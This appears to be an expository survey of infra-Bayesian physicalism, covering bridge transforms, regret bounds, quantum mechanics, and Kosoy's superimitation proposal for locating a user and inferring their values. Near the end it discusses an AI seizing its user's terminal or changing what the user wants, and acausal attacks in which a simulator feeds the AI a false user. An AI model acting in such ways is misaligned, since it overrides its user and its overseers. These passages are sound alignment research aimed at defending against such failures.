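Ogren uses the information order to construct such hypotheses from a belief about physics. One claim ranks below another if the two agree about the programs' outputs and the physical state, and physics records at least as many facts in the lower claim. A contribution may spread probability over many claims, and moving some of that probability to a claim with fewer recorded facts moves the contribution higher in the order. A contribution is maximal if no other contribution in the set is higher, which means that physics records no more facts than the set requires.

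The conservative bridge transform keeps only the maximal contributions in the result of the original transform. It then applies every rule *s* to them, so that the second condition holds:

$$\text{CBr}(\Theta)=\operatorname{cl}\{\theta^s : \theta\text{ is maximal in }\text{Br}(\Theta),\ s:\Gamma\to\Gamma\}$$

The symbol cl also adds all mixtures and limits of these contributions, and anything smaller than them. Kosoy's informal reading is that a program doesn't run unless the agent's belief about physics contains a reason it must.

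In the earlier example, the lamp was green with probability 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the program's output, and the original transform implied that the program was running at least 60% of the time. The conservative transform implies that it runs exactly 60%, because in the maximal contributions the program runs no more often than necessary.

An agent that uses the new transform can dislike the red room. If its hypothesis gives no reason for the world to run its code on either room, it plans for a loss of 5, as the designer intended, and expects the loss to rise to 8 if it enters the red room. It would also refuse to torture somebody in exchange for an ice cream, since it no longer assumes that the quarks are full of tortures. It still counts identical copies only once, so Kosoy was right that this way of counting does not by itself lead to the monotonicity principle. A selfish agent with several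 copies can now have many kinds of goal, including ones that depend on how its worst-off copy fares.

Ogren proved that applying the conservative transform twice gives the same result as applying it once, and that every computationalist hypothesis comes from applying it to some belief about physics. Averaging computationalist hypotheses, or keeping only what they have in common, produces another computationalist hypothesis. Ogren regards such properties as weak evidence that the concept is natural. They also give it an advantage over the original theory, in which keeping only what two hypotheses have in common can produce something that fails the theory's stricter condition on hypotheses.

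### What the repair costs

Ogren gives an example with two computational universes and a single possible physical state. This could be a program that outputs either 1 or 2 in a world that looks the same in both cases. An agent at first knows nothing about the output and later becomes certain that it is 1.

| What the agent believes | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| The output is 1 or 2, with Knightian uncertainty | The program may or may not be running | The program is not running |
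| The output is 1 | The program is running | The program is running |

When the agent knows nothing, its belief allows every contribution, so every claim passes the original transform's test. The conservative transform keeps only the maximal contributions, which are those in which physics is compatible with both outputs. When the agent is certain that the output is 1, both transforms count the output as physically recorded, as they do with anything the agent knows about programs.

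Under the original transform, the agent's new knowledge rules out some possibilities and leaves others open. Under the conservative transform, the agent goes from being certain that the program isn't running to being certain that it is, even though the physical world has not changed.

A more detailed physical description can cause the same reversal. If an agent describes the calculator with the dead display only by its screen, the agent is certain that the calculator isn't multiplying. Once the description includes the chip, the agent may become certain that it is. An agent that wanted to prevent suffering could therefore be certain that a data centre contained none, only because its description of the building was too rough.

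The agent's prior could restore some of the lost caution. If it gave a probability of 1% to a hypothesis in which the data centre ran a torture with a loss of 10, that hypothesis would add 0.1 to the agent's expected loss. That is enough to justify an inspection that takes few resources, but not to make the agent treat the torture as already happening. The agent's caution would then depend on whether the prior contains the right hypothesis and how much weight it has.

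The repair also creates a new problem. Counting the agent's knowledge as physically recorded was harmless when running a program could never be bad. Now an agent that counts a certain computation as bad has a reason to avoid finding out that computation's exact output, which could keep the agent from learning. Ogren suggests that the agent might have to ignore harm to people it simulates on a single trusted computer. The agent could then learn, but those people would have no protection.

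Kosoy thinks the old asymmetry remains as a limit on learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, for instance by seeing its output on a screen, but it can't become confident by observation that a program is not running, because finer structure might still be running it. This limits the regret bounds (guarantees about how well an agent learns) that anyone could hope to prove for a physicalist agent. An agent trying to create happy lives could confirm that it had succeeded, but an agent trying to prevent miserable ones would have to rely partly on its prior.

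### Treating the user as a special observer

Kosoy has also proposed a solution that keeps the original transform, based on the idea that people are not physicalists. If the user is a Cartesian agent, an AI could regard itself as an ordinary part of the universe but give the user a special status. She calls such an AI a transcartesian agent.

Each of the AI's hypotheses must include an additional function τ, which takes a physical state *x* and returns the user's history of observations and actions in that state. The AI also knows the user's source code *G*<sub>0</sub>. If τ(*x*) contains a history *h* followed by the action *a*, *G*<sub>0</sub> must return *a* when given *h*. This requirement ties the history to the user's actual decision process rather than to something that merely resembles it.

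The loss function can then apply directly to τ(*x*), without restriction. A history in which Alice suffers for years can have a higher loss than one that ends early. Because τ picks out one history, hidden copies of Alice don't affect the result, and the AI has no reason to think that her suffering is already happening elsewhere.

But τ is a bridge rule, and Kosoy and Appel had set out to eliminate bridge rules. Hypotheses in which the user's experiences are easy to locate gain weight, so the AI might come to believe the user lives in a simulation when a physicalist agent would consider this unlikely. Kosoy argues that this isn't a failure of alignment, since the user would find the same hypothesis compelling. An ideal Cartesian reasoner in the user's position would, but real users may never think of the hypothesis and might be appalled to see an AI act on it.

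A loss function that applies only to Alice's history also has the same limitations as one that applies to observations. Alice may care about strangers she will never meet, but their suffering doesn't appear in anything she sees. Kosoy says the approach can be extended to users with hidden rewards, which might cover some of these cases. She also allows a mixed loss function that depends on both the user's history and which programs the world runs. The part that depends on programs must still obey the monotonicity principle, so it could count a stranger's happiness as good but not their suffering as worse than nothing.

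## Applying the framework to learning and to quantum physics

Both versions of infra-Bayesian physicalism define what would make a policy good, but neither shows that a machine with limited time could find a good policy. For ordinary agents, learning theory fills this gap by studying how closely an agent can approach the best possible behaviour when it doesn't know at the start which world it is in.

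### Regret and traps

Regret is the difference between the loss an agent can expect and the lowest loss it could have expected if it had known its environment. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses the standard definition. For a policy π in an environment μ,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[L]-\min_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}[L],\qquad L=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\ell_t$$

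Here ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> is the loss at step *t*, and γ is a number just below 1 that sets how much future losses count. With γ = 0.9999, the agent in effect plans about 10,000 steps ahead. If losses lie between 0 and 1, 100 initial steps of useless exploration add at most about 0.01 to *L*. A set of environments is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that shrinks to zero in every environment as γ approaches 1.

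A trap is an action whose consequences the agent can never undo. Suppose an agent must choose one of two doors on its first day. In one environment, the left door leads to a loss of 0 forever and the right door to a loss of 1 forever. In the other environment, the doors are swapped. An agent that goes left with probability *q* has a regret of 1 − *q* in the first environment and *q* in the second, so its regret is at least ½ in one of them, however long it lives.

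Learning theorems usually assume that the world has no traps, which are states the agent can't recover from. A typical theorem covers worlds with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. An agent that is part of the physical world can't rely on this, because it may destroy its own hardware while testing a hypothesis. Kosoy concludes that such an agent can't in general learn which physical hypothesis is true and still be sure of low regret.

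### Learning mathematics instead of physics

In a short note written before she renamed the theory, Kosoy proposed that the agent learn facts about computable mathematics instead. Its prior ξ about the physical world stays fixed and specifies how physics depends on the outputs of programs. A wrong guess about a program's output does no lasting damage, and the agent can check the guess by running the program.

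This is still useful, because an agent with a fixed prior has to work out what each plan would lead to, which is a question about the outputs of programs. An agent that learned enough of these outputs would plan nearly as well as its prior allows. It could also respond to evidence, because a plan can prescribe different actions after different observations. But it would not be guaranteed to do well under each physical hypothesis separately.

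Kosoy divides the agent into a simulator, a learner and a controller. The learner, which does the machine learning, receives no observations from the outside world during training. Instead, it sends programs to the simulator, which runs them and returns the results. These programs might be rough simulations of possible plans. After τ steps, the learner sends a program to the controller, which is connected to the outside world and runs the program.

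Let Θ be a hypothesis about mathematics, and let *L*<sub>τ</sub>(π) be the worst-case expected loss, given Θ and ξ, if the learner follows the policy π when it has τ steps of training. Write μ<sub>τ</sub> for the policy it really follows. The agent learns Θ if

$$\sum_{\tau<N}\min_{\pi}\big(L_\tau(\pi)+d(\pi,\mu_\tau)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{\tau<N}\Big(\min_{\pi}L_\tau(\pi)+e_\tau\,\epsilon(\Theta,N)\Big)$$

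where ε(Θ, *N*) shrinks to zero as *N* grows. Averaged over all training times below *N*, the agent's loss may therefore exceed the best possible loss by only a vanishing amount. The factor *e*<sub>τ</sub> is the highest probability that the world contains a copy of the agent that trained in the way described. Without it, an agent that rarely exists could perform badly whenever it did exist and still pass.

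The distance *d* measures how differently two policies behave. Kosoy's test uses it to allow for rare bad luck, by giving a policy a low loss if it is close enough to another policy whose loss is low. The learner has to choose at random which computations to sample, because its worst-case reasoning allows for an adversary who could make any predictable sample misleading. But random samples are occasionally misleading too. If this happens once in a million runs and the world contains a billion copies of the agent, about a thousand of them will be misled.

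The definition ignores the side effects of the simulator's computations. These include physical effects, such as heat, and anything in the computations that is bad according to the loss function, such as the suffering of a simulated person. Kosoy excludes them because learning requires unlimited experiments, which an agent could not run if it were held responsible for the side effects of each one. She appeals to a principle from decision theory, that the outcome of a fair problem depends on an agent's decisions and not on how it reaches them. Soares's game, in which a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent thinks too hard, is unfair in this sense, and the definition does not help with it.

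Kosoy thinks a simulated program is unlikely to become dangerous and attack the outside world, because nothing in the training phase receives outside observations from which it could learn how. The controller does have contact with the world, but the loss accounts for what the controller's program does. Simulated people would be unprotected, as they would be under Ogren's suggestion to ignore harm on a trusted computer.

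The note sets a target but doesn't prove that any algorithm reaches it. Kosoy expects the learning rate to depend on the length of Θ and on the computing power needed to run the programs that would test it. She also conjectures that an agent facing a predictor like Omega will come to act as functional decision theory recommends, provided that the predictor's response changes only gradually with the probabilities of the agent's actions. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

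Another prediction concerns counterfactual mugging with a digit of π in place of the coin. If Omega keeps reusing the same digit, the agent learns what it is and stops paying, because the case in which Omega would reward it never happens. If Omega uses a new digit each time, the agent pays. Kosoy left the exact conditions for further research. A year after she and Appel published their theory, she wrote that she had worked mostly on simpler learning problems and had made little progress on the open problems in physicalism.

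### Infra-Bayesian learners that are still Cartesian

Those simpler problems are about Cartesian agents. The results don't show that a physicalist agent can learn anything.

In the basic case, a bandit, the agent chooses between several actions that each have fixed probabilities of different results, like a row of slot machines. In an infra-bandit, each action has a set of allowed probability distributions, and an adversary who knows the agent's policy picks one from the set every time the agent acts. An agent can learn any class of infra-bandits by playing the action with the lowest average loss so far and trying the others less and less often. If there is an action whose average loss the adversary can't push above 0.3, the agent's own average can't stay above 0.3 for long, because the agent would switch actions.

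Kosoy also proved that an agent can learn worlds with finitely many hidden states if it can get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does. Her *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds on regret for bandits of this kind. She had earlier reported total regret that grows roughly as √*n* over *n* rounds, or as log *n* if the best action is better by a clear margin. Ignoring constants, √*n* means an average regret of 1% per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.1% after a million. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the research to a broader class of decisions, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines the computing power that such learners need.

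The main purpose of infra-Bayesian learning was to let an agent behave sensibly in a world that none of its hypotheses describes completely. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the guarantees anyone can currently prove about this "pretty weak". Suppose an agent can act sensibly or waste effort, and it receives good or bad observations that don't depend on its actions. Wasting effort adds 1 to its loss, and a bad observation adds 3. A foolish policy is to waste effort for as long as good and bad observations strictly alternate.

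An agent that considers only infra-bandits can follow this policy with almost no regret. If the rules let the adversary choose every observation, the agent would lose 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 per turn if observations alternated and 3 if they were all bad, so the adversary has no reason to alternate. If the rules give the adversary less control, strict alternation soon becomes very unlikely. But a real environment isn't adversarial, and if it happened to alternate, the agent would waste effort all its life.

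A richer set of hypotheses removes some of these weaknesses. Suppose the foolish policy instead wastes effort as long as the bad observations fall exactly on the square-free numbers, which are those not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1. The agent doesn't need a hypothesis that describes this pattern, only the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is good and the rest can be anything. Under this hypothesis, the adversary can make two thirds of the observations bad, for a loss of 2 per turn. Following the square-free pattern makes only about 61% of them bad but also triggers the waste, for a total loss of about 2.8 per turn. The foolish policy would therefore have high regret, so a successful learner can't follow it. Nobody knows how rich the set of hypotheses must be to protect an agent in the real world.

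In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working example of such an agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. When they gave it a single probability distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as it should.

Aryal and colleagues then gave the agent two arms whose chances of paying out could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents that did worse had started out certain of one corner of the allowed range. As the researchers point out, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the range would also have chosen the second arm.

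Another task was Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1. The closed box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor has accuracy α and the agent takes only the closed box with probability *p*, its expected reward is

$$10\,\big[p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)\big]+(1-p)$$

This increases with *p* when α is above 0.55, and the agent switched to taking one box at that point. The agent had nothing to learn because it knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy from the start.

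In the most informative test, one arm paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better but had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
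| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior, and far better than one with a very inaccurate prior. The tradeoff was worse performance in the mostly safe worlds. Choosing the worse arm there loses 0.4 each time and, judging by the numbers, each run had about 100 choices, so the agent chose the worse arm almost every time. It had learned which arm gave rewards more often, but avoided that arm because it might be a trap. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, so its regret per round never falls to zero. They have not yet extended the method to tasks with several steps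 or to large sets of hypotheses.

### The missing prior and infinitely many programs

The learning proposal needs a prior ξ, and the defence against Putnam's computing rocks relied on a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Kosoy has sketched how to adapt Solomonoff's method to construct such a prior. Each hypothesis is a program *M* that can look up program outputs in two computational universes, the correct one and an alternative. *M* outputs whether physics rules out the alternative. It may output yes only if it has looked up some program whose output differs between the two universes. This rule ensures that physics never rules out the correct universe. *M* also reads random bits, which represent ordinary chance, and "ambiguous" bits, which represent Knightian uncertainty. A shorter *M* would presumably get more weight.

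Like Solomonoff's own prior, this one would require far too much computation. Near-optimal planning is feasible for some simple classes of worlds, such as those with a small number of states, but realistic worlds have too many. Twenty objects with ten possible conditions each have 10<sup>20</sup> joint states. Kosoy is looking for a prior that can describe a complicated world in terms of its parts and still let an agent plan in a reasonable time. She thinks large neural networks may already learn according to such a prior, but nobody understands them well enough to extract it.

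Kosoy and Appel proved their main results about the bridge transform for finitely many programs, but a prior over all possible physics should cover infinitely many. Extending the transform requires deciding which changes to the programs' outputs its test should allow. Kosoy first expected that the test could allow any continuous change, but this ran into problems. She now proposes that each new output may depend on only finitely many old outputs, and each old output may influence only finitely many new ones. This allows flipping every yes-or-no answer but not copying one program's answer to all the others, which is continuous but lets one old output influence infinitely many new ones. Someone would still have to prove the finite results again for the infinite case.

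### Quantum theory as a test

Quantum theory doesn't directly supply the set of physical states that a physicalist hypothesis needs. It gives probabilities for the results of any single measurement, but no joint probabilities for measurements that can't be made together, such as measurements of a particle's exact position and momentum.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* handles this with Knightian uncertainty. Its toy universe consists of an environment and an agent, which is just a policy π and a memory tape that records observations and actions. A physical state lists a result for every possible measurement of the whole universe at every time. The Born rule, the standard rule for quantum probabilities, gives the probability of the result *x* at time *t* as

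$$\Pr(x)=\big\|P_x\,U_\pi^{\,t}\,\Psi_0\big\|^2$$

Here Ψ<sub>0</sub> is the starting state of the universe, *U*<sub>π</sub> advances it by one step, and *P<sub>x</sub>* keeps only the part of the state in which the measurement would give *x*. The hypothesis allows every joint distribution that gives each measurement its Born probabilities. For example, if two measurements each give 0 or 1 with equal probability, their results may always agree, never agree or be unrelated. The agent also has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy.

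The bridge transform then determines which copies of the agent exist. In the smallest example, the agent measures a qubit, a quantum system with two basic states, and then takes one of two actions. The measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. According to the Copenhagen interpretation, it collapses the quantum state to a single result, so the probability that the agent doesn't see 0 is ½. The bridge transform gives a different probability.

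The program to test is the agent's code with 0 as its input, and the calculation works as it did for the lamp. If one could read only the agent's memory, changing the program's output would make a difference half of the time, so the program could be unrealised with a probability of up to ½. But the hypothesis also covers joint measurements of the agent and the qubit, some of which are more informative. One such measurement has a result that occurs with probability ⅔ for one output and 0 for the other, which lowers the limit to ⅓. The most informative measurement lowers it to 1 − √3/2, or about 0.13.

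In general, suppose an event has probability *p* under the Copenhagen interpretation, and let *q* be the highest probability that the world contains no copy of the agent that experiences it. Then

$$1-\sqrt{p\,(2-p)}\;\le\;q\;\le\;1-p$$

For an event with a probability of one in 10,000, *q* is between 0.986 and 0.9999. For an event with a probability of 99%, *q* is at most 0.01. The two approaches therefore nearly agree about events that are almost impossible or almost certain, but can differ widely about those in between. The theorem is about the absence of copies because the original transform always allows for a copy to exist.

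If the agent's policy is to take the first action whatever it sees, then after the measurement the world runs both the copy that sees 0 and the copy that sees 1 with a probability of at least ½. So a second natural guess, that only one copy exists, is also false. Under this policy, some measurement of the universe has a result that is certain. That result would have a probability of ¼ if the agent responded differently to just one of the observations, and 0 if it responded differently to both. Claims that leave at least one response open can therefore have a total probability of at most ¼ + ¼ + 0 = ½, which leaves at least ½ for the claim that both copies run.

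This makes the theory a form of the many-worlds interpretation, in which every result of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. It is unusual in that branches can seem to disappear. The agent may be more certain that a copy of it exists on Monday than that any continuation of that copy exists on Tuesday. The failures of both guesses might vanish as the number of possible actions grows, but nobody has proved this.

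The two approaches can also assign different losses to the same policy. If the agent has no further losses after seeing 0 and a loss of 1 at every step after seeing 1, its expected loss per step is ½ under the Copenhagen interpretation. A physicalist agent counts the loss in its best real history, so it expects only about 0.13. The gap doesn't narrow over time, because the first measurement determines all later losses. The lowest achievable losses per step are the same under both approaches in the long run if the agent can always get from any state to any other, the condition that also made learning possible. Without that condition, these lowest losses can differ, but a policy that is nearly optimal in the long run under one approach is also nearly optimal under the other.

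In some cases a physicalist agent would act differently from one that believed in collapse. In a thought experiment by Eugene Wigner, a friend measures a particle inside a closed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend takes the same action whatever she sees, Wigner can choose a measurement whose result is certain. A friend who believed that her measurement had collapsed the state would instead expect two results with equal probability. If her loss depends on Wigner's result, her best policy can depend on whether she believes in collapse. The physicalist calculation gives the same policy as expecting no collapse.

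A commenter asked whether one could do the same with any precise interpretation of quantum mechanics. The reply was that the usual method weights each world by its Born probability, so someone must define the worlds, and the expected loss can depend on that definition. A loss that depends on computations doesn't need one. The agreement with ordinary statistics is weaker evidence for the theory than it might seem, because the article assumes the Born rule instead of deriving it.

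The toy universe is also not physicalist, because it separates the agent from its environment, its only programs are the agent's responses, and its physics depends on the agent's policy only by assumption. A realistic hypothesis would start from laws that don't mention the agent, and the dependence would follow from what the article calls a theory of origin, an account of how the agent came to exist in that universe. Nobody has yet formally defined such a theory.

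## Specifying human values by locating a person in the world

A designer who struggles to write a program that specifies diamond is unlikely to manage one for human values. The designer could instead specify only where the goal comes from. The agent would find people in its model of the physical world and take its goal from them. This requires a definition of a person, or of something a person produces, that still applies when the agent's model of physics changes.

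### Inferring preferences from a description of physics

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) tried to do this for everybody at once. Preference utilitarianism is the view that one should satisfy the preferences of all individuals as far as possible. Economists had already formalised this view, but they started with a list of individuals and a utility function for each. A description of physics contains neither, so Oesterheld had to define which objects have preferences and what those preferences are.

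In this account, the world is a set of cells, each in one of finitely many states, with a rule that determines the next state of the whole set, as in the Game of Life. A structure is any finite group of cells together with their current states. A utility function *u* assigns a number to each complete history *h* of the world.

To find out what a strange organism wants, one might put it in different surroundings and see what it reliably brings about. This can mislead, because some outcomes are common anyway. Entropy increases around nearly everything, but we don't conclude that everything wants more entropy. Somebody could also invent a very specific goal that happens to fit whatever the organism does. Oesterheld handles both problems with Bayes' theorem. The probability that a structure *str*, existing at time step *i*, has the goal *u* is

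$$P(u\mid str@i)=\frac{P(str@i\mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str@i)}$$

*P*(*u*) is the plausibility of the goal before one looks at the structure, and it could favour simple goals as Solomonoff's method favours short programs. *P*(*str@i* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational being who wanted to maximise *u* would have chosen to put this structure there at that time. No such being needs to exist. Oesterheld treats having a goal as the same thing as being what somebody with that goal would have chosen.

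Suppose any of 1,000 structures could occupy a patch of cells. The only candidate goals are to keep a nearby cell on, with a prior probability of 0.2, and to care about nothing, with a prior of 0.8. A being that cared about nothing would choose each structure with probability 0.001. If only ten structures keep the cell on, a being that wanted it on would choose each of those with probability 0.1. Each of the ten therefore has the goal with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.0008), or about 96%. If 500 structures keep the cell on, the probability falls to 33%.

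The value of a history is the sum, over all times and all structures, of each structure's expected utility:

$$W(h)=\sum_i\ \sum_{str@i}\ \sum_u P(u\mid str@i)\,u(h)$$

Nobody has to decide which structures count as people. Oesterheld expects that a rock's utility function would almost certainly give every history the same value, so the rock should make no difference to any choice.

Nobody can compute this sum, and applying it to our world would require complete information about every particle. The sum may also be infinite, although one can sometimes still compare two histories by adding up the differences between them. The functions *u* and 2*u* describe the same preferences, but 2*u* counts twice as much. Oesterheld sets this familiar problem aside. A full definition of *P*(*str@i* | *u*) would require an agreed theory of rational choice.

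Oesterheld also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. This is a serious concern because the sum counts every finite group of cells as a structure, so a brain and the same brain without one of its cells both count. A patch of 100 cells contains 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) groups, and each further cell doubles the number. Unless the probabilities compensate, a creature's size could matter far more than its preferences.

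### Superimitation

Oesterheld's formula applies to a world whose physics is already known. Kosoy proposes looking for only one person, the user, and searching among programs instead of groups of cells, so that the same definition applies under every hypothesis about physics. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy defines superimitation as behaviour that pursues another agent's goals significantly better than that agent does. A superimitator works out what the person was trying to achieve and uses its own advantages, such as a faster computer, to achieve it, whereas an ordinary imitator also copies the person's mistakes.

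For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would

1. find all the agents among the programs that the universe runs,
2. pick out the user, and discard the hypothesis if no agent fits or more than one does,
3. infer the user's utility function.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using the utility function of the user it found under each hypothesis. Kosoy presents this as a description of what the AI should optimise. She hopes a practical algorithm can approximate it without examining every hypothesis.

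She also suggests having the possible users then bargain with one another. The AI would look for a policy that maximises the product of their gains over the policy it had already chosen. Suppose the original policy gives each of two possible users a utility of 2. An alternative that gives them 4 and 4 has a product of 2 × 2 = 4, so the AI would prefer it to one that gives them 5 and 3, where the product is 3 × 1 = 3.

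### Measuring how well a program pursues a goal

The bridge transform identifies the programs that the universe runs, but most of them are not agents. To recognise the agents, Kosoy relies on the measure of intelligence that she and Appel had defined in 2021. Let *G* be a program and *G*\* the policy it follows. Write *L*<sub>pol</sub>(π) for the loss of a policy π, scored as in the earlier section on loss functions under a prior ζ. If ξ is a probability distribution over policies that serves as a baseline, Kosoy and Appel define the physicalist intelligence of *G* for the loss function *L* as

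$$g(G\mid\xi;\zeta,L)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[L_{\text{pol}}(\pi)\le L_{\text{pol}}(G^*)\big]$$

The score is higher when fewer policies drawn at random from the baseline do at least as well as the program's policy. It is 10 bits if one in 1,024 does, as in the earlier example, and 1 bit if half do.

Any behaviour scores highly for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used reasoning of this kind to argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal what somebody wants. Kosoy's answer is to penalise complicated goals. An early version of her proposal gives a utility function *U* the probability

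$$\Pr(U)\ \propto\ \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\pi\text{ does at least as well as }G^*\text{ for }U\big]}=2^{\,g-K(U)}$$

where *K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *U*. This has the same form as Oesterheld's use of Bayes' theorem. A simple goal starts with more weight, and it gains more if few other policies would have served it as well. For example, suppose somebody chooses tea over coffee ten times in a row, and the baseline treats all sequences of choices equally. The goal "always choose tea" then earns 10 bits, so if it takes four bits to describe, it explains the choices with six bits to spare. Ten choices without any pattern take about ten bits to describe, so the goal of making exactly those choices has nothing to spare.

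The result depends on the baseline distribution over policies. If all policies are equally likely, and a person makes many more choices in life than the number of bits needed to describe their brain, the trivial goal of doing whatever that brain does could explain their behaviour better than any goal they would recognise. Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies, which solves this problem. If the person's policy takes *B* bits to describe, a random draw produces it with probability about 2<sup>−*B*</sup>. No goal can then gain more than about *B* bits from the person's behaviour, and the trivial goal takes roughly as many bits to describe as it gains.

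### Picking out the user

The universe runs many agents besides the user, including animals, people who lived long ago, and perhaps aliens and other AIs. To single out the user, Kosoy imagines that the AI is turned on in a room with them. The user sees everything the AI outputs, and a camera shows the AI much of what the user does. No other agent has such a short causal loop with the AI so early in the AI's history.

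One agent's influence on another can in principle be measured by supposing that the first acts at random at some moment and asking how much the other's observations reveal about the action. If the AI types one of 32 characters at random, a user who sees the screen learns five bits, while somebody in the next room who hears only the click of a key learns nothing about which character it was.

In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026), Wyeth doubts that anyone can specify a person with mathematical precision, and he challenges readers to write a formula for their favourite human. Shortcuts such as "the agent with access to this terminal" may not match the designer's intentions, because the AI could seize the terminal and then fit the description itself.

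Kosoy's design handles the case of the seized terminal because the AI considers only the user's past, before it began to influence them. For the same reason, it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. It still has access to everything the user would have done in other situations, because the theory treats the user as a program.

In an earlier version, the user also had to be a precursor, meaning an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. This rules out any agent the AI creates. But the test can't be applied if the user built the AI with certainty under a hypothesis, because the hypothesis then includes no case in which they didn't. Kosoy suggested that the AI could then use vaguer versions of the hypothesis.

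A person also has no obvious boundary. The input might be the light that falls on the retina or the signals that reach the cortex, and an inner monologue might count as either input or output. Kosoy hopes the measure of agency will settle this so that the designer doesn't have to choose the boundary, but she doesn't know how it would work out for people. She adds that the designer would have to make sure the room contained no other agents.

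*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, by Soto, raises a problem with the list of programs. (PreDCA was the original name of superimitation.) Suppose one program tries to prove that a set of axioms is consistent, and another tries to prove it inconsistent. If one succeeds, the other can't. A universe that runs only the first therefore also contains information about what the second would output, so the bridge transform counts both as running. The AI could then find an agent that nobody is physically running.

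Kosoy expects several equivalent programs to match the user and suggests choosing the one with the shortest description. But that program may not be the one the user's brain runs. Soto thinks the problem is so deeply built into the theory that solving it will take a breakthrough. He said the same about the monotonicity principle, which Ogren's revision has since removed.

### Users who are not rational

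A common objection is that people are too irrational and inconsistent to have utility functions. Kosoy replies that anyone who asks whether an AI is aligned, or which AI to build, already assumes that people have more or less definite values. She compares these values to the Sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun. Researchers might have to extend the framework if a person turned out to consist of several agents, or to want different things at different times, though those agents might cooperate so well that they would behave like one.

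The comparison is reassuring only if different ways of idealising a person lead to nearly the same goal. Adding or removing a few particles at the Sun's edge hardly moves its centre. But a man who smokes every day and says every day that he wants to stop could have the goal of smoking, or the goal of stopping and a habit that gets in the way. An AI that pursued the first goal would do the opposite of one that pursued the second. Soto similarly worries that a whole society's biases might be too systematic for any method to tell apart from its values.

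In her own analysis, Kosoy expects the AI to be able to infer a goal exactly only from a perfect agent, whose behaviour nobody can improve on. For an imperfect user, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of the AI pursuing it more effectively than the user does. Even a perfect agent's goal may be ambiguous. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI would follow the same policy for two utility functions, the two must be equivalent in a certain local sense, but she later noted that this is false as stated, though other versions may be true.

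Wyeth objects that people don't perfectly match any mathematical object of a reasonable size. He thinks a superintelligent agent would be dangerously unpredictable if none of its hypotheses described its user correctly. Kosoy's general answer to such mismatches is infra-Bayesian learning, whose guarantees are still weak.

### Hostile hypotheses

The AI could also find the wrong user because it believes the wrong hypothesis. In an acausal attack, a distant agent such as Mu simulates the AI's surroundings to make the AI believe it is in the simulation. If the AI looked for its user in the simulation, Mu could try to supply a false one.

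Kosoy calls an AI aligned if it maximises the user's utility according to the user's own beliefs. This need not handicap the AI, because it would only start from those beliefs and could then gather more evidence than the user ever could. The condition is meant to keep the AI from adopting a hypothesis that the user would have rejected.

The defence relies on Kosoy's conjecture that physicalist agents with the same evidence and similar starting beliefs will agree. Suppose Mu simulates what Alice sees. If Alice can see Bob, Mu has to simulate him too. If Bob is also a physicalist, he should expect to be in that simulation about as much as Alice does. Cartesian agents don't agree in this way, because each looks for whoever would have a reason to simulate its own point of view.

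Mu might save effort by simulating Bob only roughly, so that Bob would not recognise the result as himself. Kosoy replies that the copy would still have to be good enough to fool the AI, and that the test for agents could also accept rough copies. Mu might also try to create an agent more closely connected to the AI than the user is. But a convincing simulation has to reproduce the AI and the user responding to each other, so the loop between the user and the AI would be just as short. If the new agent also met the definition of a user, there would be two users and the AI would discard the hypothesis.

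Soto is not convinced, because an AI that can learn the truth about the universe has to consider an enormous range of hypotheses, and some attackers in that range will resemble people as closely as the AI's evidence allows. He suspects that weeding out hostile hypotheses will remain the main source of danger. Kosoy answers that cryptographers also face an endless variety of attacks, yet have protocols that are immune to all of them under stated assumptions. She hopes to turn her informal arguments into a theorem that offers a similar guarantee.

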